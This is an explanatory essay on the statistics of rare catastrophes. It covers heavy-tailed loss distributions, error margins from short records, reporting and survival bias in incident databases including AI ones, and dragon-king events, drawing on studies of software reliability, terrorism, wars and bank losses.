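Data breaches cluster, perhaps because attackers reuse a method that works. If hacks arrived independently at a steady rate, the variance of the six-monthly counts would roughly equal the mean, but it was two to three and a half times as large. Clustering makes 100 breaches less informative than 100 independent events, and makes several large losses in one year more likely than the simple calculation implies.

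They also violate the assumption of a single distribution, since α changed over time. An analyst can let α drift, as Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette did, but the forecast then depends on how the drift continues. They estimated that α was falling by 0.025 a year. At that pace it would reach zero around 2030, but an ordinary power law needs a positive α, so the decline had to slow. For hacks, α apparently levelled off after 2015.

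The threshold is harder to check. The theorem guarantees a good approximation if the threshold is high enough, but how high it must be depends on the unknown distribution. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette add that extreme-value theory can't account for a separate regime of larger events that has not yet appeared in the data.

A mixture of two kinds of incident can break the assumptions even if nothing changes over time. Suppose 95 of the 100 events above $1 million come from a common kind of failure with α = 1.5, and five from a rarer kind with α = 0.7. An analyst who pools them would get a Hill estimate of about 1.4 and predict a $1 billion event once in 1,800 years. Such events would actually occur about once in 230 years, and the rarer kind of failure would cause 93% of them.

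The analyst could discover the mistake by raising the threshold, because the rarer kind of event outnumbers the common kind above about $40 million. But a ten-year record would contain, on average, fewer than one event that large.

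## What a short record can show about rare events

Even if severities follow a power law and nothing changes over time, an analyst can't estimate the rate of catastrophes precisely from only a few events. "Catastrophe" still means a loss of $1 billion or more, except for terrorism and war, where the thresholds below are in deaths.

### The margin of error on α

The standard error of the Hill estimate is approximately

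standard error = α / √n

where n is the number of events above the threshold. About 95% of the time, the true α is within two standard errors of the estimate. The table applies this to ten-year records of losses above $1 million, with α estimated at 1 in each case.

| Events in the record | 95% range for α | One $1 billion event every (best estimate) | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.56–1.44 | 500 years | 24–10,000 years |
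| 100 | 0.80–1.20 | 100 years | 25–400 years |
| 400 | 0.90–1.10 | 25 years | 13–49 years |

An insurer with 20 recorded losses has a best estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe that is one-fifth that of an insurer with 100. But the upper ends of their uncertainty ranges are almost the same, because a very heavy tail is harder to rule out with fewer losses.

The number of events is also subject to chance, but this matters much less than the error in α. If 20 events occurred in ten years, the long-run average could be from 12 to 31 per decade, which changes the answer by a factor of less than two, whereas the error in α changes it by a factor of about 20 in either direction.

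To estimate the rate of $1 billion events to within a factor of two, the insurer would need data on nearly 400 losses above $1 million. At ten losses a year, collecting that data would take almost 40 years, and few technologies stay the same for that long.

### When there has been no catastrophe

Suppose that catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

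e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in n years, the 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/n. ChatGPT has been public for about four years. Someone who counts no AI catastrophes in that time, leaving copyright settlements aside, can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. A rate of one every two years is therefore still consistent with the record. Lowering the limit to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

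The true rate may be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A short record with no events is little help in telling one low rate from another, as with core damage at nuclear plants.

Running many copies of a system at once provides evidence faster, but only about risks that every copy faces. A billion harmless chatbot conversations are good evidence about the risk per conversation, but they show little about what an agent would do with control of a power grid.

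### Testing for very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly planes. US guidance for airliners calls for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

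In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

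Programs get more reliable as programmers fix bugs, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement in one program. Its chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Programmers can remove nearly all the failures that users see while leaving most of these rare faults in place.

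Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and the system runs for a time t₀ without failing, then

chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. Four years without a failure therefore justify a 50% chance of another four, and justifying the same chance of a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

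The formula treats all failure rates as equally likely, so "no information" is a questionable description of its starting point. This assumption puts most of the weight on very high rates, which few people would expect of a system that engineers thought fit to test. It also gives the same 95% limit as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an observer with good reasons for optimism will be more confident, but show that the confidence then comes mainly from those reasons. An observer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand.

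Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulation, and the program that checks its results, can be trusted. They also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and they reject a common reading of their work as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

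### What prior knowledge can add

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that this number can be reduced by including how confident engineers are, before road testing, that the car meets a goal such as being 100 times safer than a human driver. They then make the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that confidence. If the engineers are 90% confident, 69 million miles without a death are enough, but if they are 10% confident, the car needs 476 million, more than the rule of three requires.

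In the 90% case, the most pessimistic assumption is a 10% chance that the car is very slightly worse than a human. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The chance of covering 69 million miles without a death would be 47% for a car about as dangerous as a human and 99% for a car that met the goal. A clean record over that distance therefore roughly doubles the odds, which is just enough to reach 19 to 1.

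Updates can erase much of this advantage. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles and the company releases a new version. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million clean miles to make the same claim, or 170 million if it is only 80% confident. AI developers would face this problem every few months, when they replace their models.

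Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, simplify the problem by asking only whether a system will get through a limited period without a mishap. If experts are 90% confident that the system has no dangerous design faults, one year without a mishap supports roughly 95% confidence that the next five years will also pass without one. If the experts are 50% confident, the same record supports that level of confidence for only about the next ten weeks.

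Both figures assume constant use. If a factory adds cars to the fleet at a steady pace, the five years shrink to about a year and a half, because the same amount of driving happens sooner. If use doubles every year, as it might for a popular AI system, the period stays at about 2.6 years however long the clean record gets.

These methods are sound, but they depend on the initial confidence being justified. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a stop. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a general-purpose AI model has no fault that could cause a catastrophe.

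### How likely was 11 September?

Terrorism has a much longer record than AI, with many more events. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They estimated the chance that at least one attack in that period would be as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The next deadliest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

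The researchers left out the New York attack and drew 10,000 random samples from the other attacks, with repeats allowed. They fitted a model to the tail of each sample, used it to estimate the chance of an attack as large as the one in New York, and averaged the estimates. The variation between the estimates shows how much the answer depends on which attacks happened to occur.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
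| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, threshold chosen for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law from 10 deaths up | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential from 10 deaths up | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal from 10 deaths up | 11% | 6–17% |

The data were compatible with a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential, which has a heavy tail that eventually falls faster than a power law. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the size of the September 11 attack was not a statistical fluke, since even the lognormal gives it an 11% chance. They got a similar result using only attacks up to 1998, so an analyst could have known before 2001 that an attack this large was a realistic possibility.

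This case was easy in some ways, because there were roughly a thousand attacks with at least ten deaths and the New York attack was less than six times as deadly as the next largest. An analyst who extrapolates from AI incidents to a loss a hundred times larger than any in the record should expect the models to disagree by much more than a factor of three.

The range of 11–35% is also too narrow. International attacks make up 12% of the database but have a much heavier tail, with an α of 0.93 compared with 1.4 for all attacks. When Clauset and Woodard analysed them alone, they estimated a 48% chance of an attack as large as New York's. The chance for all attacks must be at least as high as for international ones, which are a subset, so the two estimates can't both be right. When they sorted the attacks by weapon, the estimate was 56%.

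The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depend even more on how many attacks occur. The chance of another attack on this scale was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. All three attack rates were plausible, because the annual count had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely as a result of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The journal published the paper with several responses, which questioned how best to model rare events and whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). Clauset and Woodard themselves doubt that a stationary process is realistic over long periods. The forecasts are nearly impossible to check. With 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without a catastrophe had a 54% chance under the power law and an 81% chance under the lognormal, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lognormal.

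### The peace since 1945

No war since 1945 has been nearly as deadly as the Second World War, but researchers disagree about whether such wars have become less likely. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, analysed the wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reports that there were 95, one every 1.91 years on average, and that battle deaths per war ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million.

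The distribution of battle deaths in wars has an extremely heavy tail. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports a fit equivalent to an α of 0.53 ± 0.07 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. With that α, one in 61 such wars would be at least as deadly as the Second World War. Lowering or raising α by two standard errors changes this to one in 21 or one in 180, respectively.

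Clauset simulated histories in which the frequency and severity of wars never change, and compared them with the historical record. Neither the peace since 1945 nor the 30 violent years before it was unusual in the simulations. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

The test could easily miss a large change in the risk of war, so this result does not show that the risk has stayed the same. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found that conflicts with more than 5 million deaths have occurred once every 93 years on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in 60 years is 52%, and it would be 72% if the rate had halved. By the rule of three, ruling out the old rate would take about 280 years without such a conflict.

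Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 and found no trend. For the 331 that killed more than 25,000 people, they estimated an α of about 0.67, which would mean an infinite average if deaths had no upper limit. Using the world's population as the limit, they calculated that the true average death toll, scaled to today's population, is about twice the average in the record. So even a 2,000-year record may be too short to estimate an average, because much of the expected harm comes from wars larger than any so far. The calculation assumes the fitted curve holds up to human extinction, although no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity.

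Their main target was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined. Taleb had already called the "long peace" a statistical illusion in 2012, and Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his book describes the past and does not rule out another huge war. But he also thinks luck is unlikely to explain the peace between great powers and developed countries. He points out that these countries had cut conscription and military spending as a share of GDP, and had stopped planning wars against one another. Most of his reasons, like these, don't depend on counting wars. He adds that wars can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive.

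*No peace in our time?*, a forum post about an earlier draft of Cirillo and Taleb's paper, notes that large wars look much more frequent after adjusting for population. In the published version of the paper, wars that would kill 10 million people at today's population occur once every 52 years on average. According to the post, none has happened since 1945, unless one accepts the highest estimate of the Korean War's death toll. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is about 26%, which slightly favours Pinker but is far from conclusive.

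I̶n̶ practice the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

We can't detect even a halving of the risk from counts of very large wars, so any argument that the risk has really changed needs other evidence, such as Pinker's. That evidence is hard to quantify and can go out of date. Pinker also wrote that conquest had almost disappeared, and ten years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was clearly in decline and cited a recent peace of nearly forty years.

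Clauset used only the dates and sizes of wars. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might need less than 100 to 140 years to detect a change. Similarly, details about the causes of AI incidents could partly make up for a short record.

### When the model may be wrong

All these margins of error are too small if the model itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this possibility can matter more than everything in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

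P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

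A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

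The same reasoning applies to the choice of tail. In the earlier example, a lognormal and a power law fitted the same ten years of losses, but the lognormal implied a $1 billion event once in 3,600 years and the power law once in 100 years. An analyst who is 90% sure of the lognormal and gives the power law the other 10% should expect 0.9/3,600 + 0.1/100 = 0.00125 such events a year, or one in 800 years. The power law accounts for 80% of that risk, although the analyst thinks it is probably wrong.

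Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. Larger estimates can be corrected in either direction. If a speculative model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 50% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is actually 1%, the overall estimate falls to 5.5%.

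A bigger weakness is that nobody knows P(X | not A). If the catastrophe would still have a one in a billion chance when the argument fails, the total doesn't change. The formula therefore can't provide a better estimate on its own, but it does show that a one in a billion estimate is only as reliable as the reasons for thinking the event unlikely even if the argument is wrong. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, because both would have to fail, but two models fitted to the same incident database would not be independent.

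Some regulators deal with the problem by refusing to accept claims of very low failure rates. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described British guidelines under which nuclear plants could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety systems.

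## How reporting and survival bias distort tail estimates

The margins of error in the previous section assume that the recorded events are a fair sample of those that happened. If large events are more likely to be recorded than small ones, a longer record shrinks the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias. "Catastrophe" again means a loss of $1 billion or more, except in the last part, which is about human extinction.

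### When small losses go missing

Suppose that severities follow a power law with tail exponent α, so the number of events of about size s is proportional to s^(−α−1). Suppose also that the chance of an event entering the record rises as s^b. Multiplying the two gives

recorded events of size s ∝ s^(−α−1) × s^b = s^(−(α−b)−1)

This is another power law, with exponent α − b. If the true α is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the recorded data have an exponent of 1.0. Because the recorded data still fit a power law, testing for that fit won't reveal the problem.

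The distortion stops at the size where every loss enters the record, because a probability can't exceed 100%. With b at 0.5, the chance of entering the record rises tenfold for every hundredfold increase in size. If 10% of $1 million losses enter the record, all losses of $100 million or more do, and above that size the record has the true exponent. The table shows an example with 1,000 losses above $1 million in ten years.

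| Loss greater than | Losses that happened | Losses in the record | Power law fitted to the record (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| $10 million | 32 | 15 | 15 |
| $100 million | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The fitted curve predicts a $1 billion loss once every 67 years, but the true rate is once every 316 years. For a $10 billion loss, the fitted rate is 15 times the true rate. Correcting only the exponent makes the estimated rate too low. An analyst who used the right α of 1.5 with the 150 recorded losses would predict a $1 billion loss once every 2,100 years, because the count is still missing 850 smaller losses.

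Bank losses show how large reporting bias can be. In *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003) studied two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, compiled from news reports, court filings and regulatory filings. They estimated that a $5 million loss had a 10% chance of appearing in the databases, an $86 million loss a 50% chance, and a $500 million loss an 80% chance. One loss in 100 exceeded $300 million in the raw data, but after they corrected for these differences in reporting, the threshold fell to about $20 million, and α was about 1.5.

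The raw data show the pattern the derivation predicts, with the curve getting steeper at larger losses, where the record is more complete. Half of the recorded US losses were above $6 million, a quarter above $17 million and 5% above roughly $90 million. That implies an exponent of 0.67 between the first two sizes and 0.97 between the last two.

Differences of this size greatly change how much money a bank needs to cover its losses. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues calculated that a bank with 60 losses above $1 million a year would need $600 million to cover all but the worst year in a thousand if α is about 1.8, and $4 billion if α is about 1.3.

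Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an AI incident must pass to enter a database: the harm is detectable, someone recognises it as an AI failure, a record of it survives, the record reaches someone who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the report fits the database's definitions. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so their exponents add. If each chance rises only as severity to the power 0.1, the chance of passing all six rises as severity to the power 0.6, so b is 0.6.

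However, b may be smaller for AI than for banks, because news coverage depends on drama as well as the size of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral to enter a database easily, even though it may do almost no harm. They think a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few speak English, would probably never appear.

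### When large losses go missing

If companies hide their worst cases, b is negative and the tail looks too light. With b at −0.3, a true α of 1.5 looks like 1.8. Extrapolating from $1 million to $1 billion then understates the rate of $1 billion losses about eightfold, even if every $1 million loss is recorded. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the record gets less complete as losses get larger.

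De Fontnouvelle and colleagues name confidential legal settlements as one reason some bank losses go unreported, and Mengesha and colleagues note that governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security. A listed company would struggle to hide a $1 billion loss, but it could much more easily hide a near miss that might have cost as much. BP's databases, for example, omitted some of the vapour releases at Texas City.

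Other losses are in the record but not yet at their full size. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues excluded estimated losses and unsettled lawsuits, so a case that takes years to settle is missing from their data until it does. By that rule, the copyright case against Anthropic would have been left out until it settled for $1.5 billion. If every recorded loss eventually triples, α stays the same, but with an α of 1.5 there are about five times as many losses above $1 billion. If large losses grow by a larger factor than small ones, α falls too. For example, if the final loss in millions of dollars is the early figure raised to the power 1.2, an α of 1.5 becomes 1.25.

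Some harms are too diffuse to be recorded as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They extrapolated this rough figure from OpenAI's data on its own users, but it is at least 36 times the number of conversations in the matching AI Incident Database entries. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC, another public repository, listed 411 "issues" separately from its 1,009 incidents in September 2024. A separate list can include problems that aren't single events, but an analyst must still decide which harms to group together before placing them on a severity curve.

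Databases can also split one event into several entries. The OECD's monitor groups news articles in a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of the same event may become a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots and self-harm, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

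How duplicate entries affect the tail depends on how the analyst assigns severity. If a $1 billion failure becomes 100 entries, assigning $10 million to each removes the catastrophe from the data, while assigning the full $1 billion to each counts it 100 times. Large events probably get more follow-up coverage and therefore more duplicates, so repeating the full loss makes the tail look too heavy. Merging separate events has the same effect. The AI Incident Database sometimes combines closely related events in one entry, and 100 separate frauds of $10 million each, if merged, would look like a single $1 billion loss.

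### Finding and correcting the gaps

The simplest way to correct for missing small losses is to discard all losses below the size at which the record becomes complete. Seismologists do this with earthquakes too weak for their instruments to detect reliably. A Hill plot can help find this threshold. In the example above, the expected estimate of α is 1.0 with a threshold of $1 million, 1.1 with $10 million and 1.5 with $100 million.

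With a record this small, though, the analyst probably wouldn't notice the change. The record has only 15 losses above $10 million, which gives a standard error of about 0.3, and only one above $100 million, the range where the record is complete.

A known, fixed reporting cut-off doesn't distort the tail estimate if severities follow a power law, because the exponent is the same above any threshold. For other distributions, the analyst has to account for the cut-off when fitting. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) examined two methods that skip this step. One typically overestimated the annual loss a bank would expect to exceed once in 1,000 years, and the other underestimated it in all practical cases.

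The cut-off may also rise over time. Novel incidents are more likely to enter the databases, so as AI failures become routine, journalists may ignore larger and larger ones. The average recorded loss would then rise even if incidents had not become more severe. One warning sign is that the number of small entries falls while the number of large ones holds steady. To compare years, the analyst should find the highest cut-off needed for any year and apply it to every year.

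A curve that steepens with size could mean either that small losses are missing from the data or that the true losses follow a lognormal distribution. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues could separate the two explanations only by assuming that the true losses follow a power law. If the true distribution is closer to a lognormal, they inferred some small losses that never happened.

Data from outside the record can help estimate the share of losses missing from it. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) tested the use of a count of losses below the reporting threshold, without their sizes. In simulations, adding this count made estimates of the missing share much less biased and less variable. An AI company could keep such a count for minor failures without investigating each one. Where no count exists, Guillen, Gustafsson and colleagues, in *Using External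 Data in Operational Risk*, propose combining the loss data with experts' opinions on how likely under-reporting is.

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist tags some animals, releases them, and later checks how many animals in a second sample have tags. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, if every animal is equally likely to be caught, the share of tagged animals in the second sample should match the share of the whole population in the first. For two databases with n₁ and n₂ incidents, of which n₁₂ appear in both,

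total incidents ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

An analyst can estimate how the chance of an incident being recorded rises with severity by using the overlap between two databases to estimate the total number of incidents at each size of loss. Suppose the databases contain 400 and 300 small incidents, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 4,000 (400 × 300 / 30), and the databases together hold 17% of them. If they contain 40 and 30 large incidents, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50, and they hold 92%.

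*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) extends the method to severity. It uses several reporting systems to estimate both how many incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them.

The main difficulty for AI is that the databases are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on largely the same news sources. Suppose 200 of 1,000 incidents reach the news, and each database independently picks up half of those. Each would have 100 incidents, with 50 in common, so the estimated total would be 200. That estimate misses the 800 incidents that never reached the news. Comparing a news database with insurance claims or court records would be a better test.

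Matching entries between databases is also difficult. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIAAIC, which had 905 entries in May 2024, with the AI Incident Database, which had 657. The two have different data fields, and AIAAIC also includes controversies, which may not involve any harm.

Capture-recapture may work better inside a company, where engineers can set up separate logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and sets out six conditions for using it, though all of its data are synthetic.

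### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on the historical record therefore underestimate how often events that could have wiped out humanity occur, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among 100 such planets, we would expect 50 to have no eruption and observers to survive on five of the other 50. Of the 55 planets that still have observers, only five, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. If nobody ever survived an eruption, observers would never find one in their past, however common eruptions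 were. They conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that nobody survives.

Survival bias weakens a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays. Observers would find a surviving Earth even if such disasters were frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way around this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, using the date when the Earth formed. If disasters that sterilise planets were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the rate of such disasters below one per billion years.

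Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this idea. He accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but argues that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel out. We can check this by adding 100 safer planets, where an eruption is just as deadly but has only a 10% chance of happening.

| | 100 dangerous planets | 100 safer planets |
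| --- | --- | --- |
| No eruption | 50 | 90 |
| Eruption, observers survive | 5 | 1 |
| Eruption, no survivors | 45 | 9 |

An observer who finds a past eruption should think the planet is five times as likely to be dangerous as not. The odds would be the same, 50 to 10, if eruptions were harmless. An observer who finds no past eruption should put the odds at 50 to 90, whether or not eruptions are deadly. The deadliness of eruptions therefore doesn't affect what observers should infer about the eruption rate.

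Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that this treats our existence as evidence, when we could never have observed the alternative. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so everyone would agree that humanity's survival is evidence for her about the risk. Thomas argues that a human with the same historical data has no relevant evidence that the Martian lacks, and so should draw the same conclusion.

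He also explains why ordinary survivorship bias is different. A researcher who seeks out centenarians learns little from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their survival would be informative. Thomas's argument seems right to us, although he acknowledges that it depends on contested choices about how to reason from one's own existence.

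The dispute over the anthropic shadow is irrelevant to most AI outcomes. A $1 billion loss, or even an attack that killed a million people, would leave plenty of people to record it. The shadow could matter only for outcomes that leave nobody to do so, above all human extinction. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among human-made extinction risks, but they say that we can generally learn little about such risks from the distant past.

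Even for extinction, the answer makes little difference so far. The four years since ChatGPT's release rule out only very high extinction rates if Thomas is right, and no rates at all if Ćirković and colleagues are right. The disagreement would matter more after a century of living with powerful AI. By the rule of three, Thomas's view would then put the upper limit at 3% a year, while theirs would still provide no limit.

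## Dragon kings: extreme events beyond the power law

Even a complete and unbiased record of small events can be a poor guide to the largest events if a different mechanism produces them. Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, calls such events dragon kings and argues that they happen more often than a power law fitted to the smaller events predicts. "Catastrophe" again means a loss of $1 billion or more.

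### Dragon kings, black swans and large draws

Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) explains the name. Some kings are far richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon is a different kind of animal. A dragon king is therefore an event that is too large for the distribution that fits the other events and has a cause that the others lack. For example, the populations of French cities follow a power law with α close to 1, but Paris is several times larger than that law predicts, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government.

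Power laws also produce enormous events, so size alone does not make an event a dragon king. In a power law, the chance that the largest event is more than r times as large as the second largest is r^(−α). The largest event is therefore more than ten times as large as the second largest in 10% of records when α = 1, and in 28% when α = 0.55. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) cites Main and Naylor's warning that a gap like this can easily lead a researcher to see a dragon king where there is none.

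Taleb's "black swan" is an event that takes people by surprise, has extreme effects and looks explicable afterwards. He calls extreme events that scientists can describe with power laws "gray swans", as Weron (2012) notes in a talk. Sornette uses "black swan" more loosely, for any large event drawn from a power law. On that view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that didn't stop, so nothing distinguishes it in advance. A dragon king might give some warning, because its special cause may be visible before the event.

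Sornette's idea came from stock markets. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or once in 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, but markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades. He concluded that losses become dependent on one another during a crash, so a list of daily returns does not show the real danger. He measured drawdowns instead, the total fall from a peak to the next low. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that the most extreme drawdowns are 10 to 100 times more frequent than the ordinary ones would suggest.

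### Proposed mechanisms

Positive feedback is the simplest mechanism. Falling prices lead investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. Similarly, each crack in a material under load puts more stress on the parts that are still intact. The sizes of the small cracks follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest of them.

Synchronisation can have the same effect. Sornette and Ouillon describe a computer model of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a rough surface. When the springs are loose, a few blocks slip at a time and the sizes of the slips follow a power law. When the springs are stiff, all the blocks slip together much more often than the power law predicts.

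Some experimental evidence for this comes from epilepsy. Osorio and colleagues gave rats a drug that makes neurons excite one another more strongly. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energy followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest doses they could tolerate, a separate group of very large seizures appeared as well. This is better evidence than most in the field because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect, but it doesn't show that power stations or markets behave in the same way.

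An event can also become hard to stop once it crosses a threshold. A large enough avalanche fills the gaps in the terrain or flattens the forest in its path, and so travels much further than smaller avalanches on the same slope.

### Can anyone predict them?

Sornette claims that dragon kings are partly predictable because these mechanisms leave traces as they build up. His strongest case is again material failure. As engineers raise the pressure in a rocket's tank, the cracking sounds accelerate, and he predicts the point of rupture by fitting a curve to them. He reported in 2009 that the European aerospace industry was using the method routinely.

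For markets, he looks for prices that grow faster than exponentially, with oscillations that speed up as the bubble nears its end. In July 2009 he and his colleagues predicted that a bubble in Shanghai shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and fell by more than a fifth that month. That is an impressive near miss, and he counts three other forecasts from the same period as successes. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) also lists a warning made before US house prices peaked in 2006. But we can't work out a success rate without knowing how many warnings were false alarms. The method also predicts only the end of a bubble, which can be a plateau or a slow decline rather than a crash.

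Electricity prices give a more modest example. Weron presents data on 142 weeks in one power market, grouped by the ratio of forecast demand to generating capacity. There was one price spike in the 56 weeks when the ratio was below about 0.91, and there were 12 in the other 86. The ratio is therefore useful for predicting spikes, but 11 of those 12 came when it was between 0.91 and 0.96, and only one came in the 43 weeks when it was higher.

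Some dragon kings may not be recognisable until it is too late. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025) finds that, of the two Chinese earthquakes, Tangshan was more clearly an outlier after the main shocks. It concludes that some large earthquakes may show their character mainly in how they rupture and what follows, and it describes its method as a probabilistic diagnostic. In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026), Sornette himself claims only that dragon kings are "in principle, more diagnosable" than black swans.

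### How to test for one

The basic test is to fit a power law to the tail without the largest events, then calculate how likely that power law is to produce events as large as the ones left out. If the probability is very low, the excluded events are outliers. They are dragon kings only if they also have a different cause from the smaller events, which the test can't establish.

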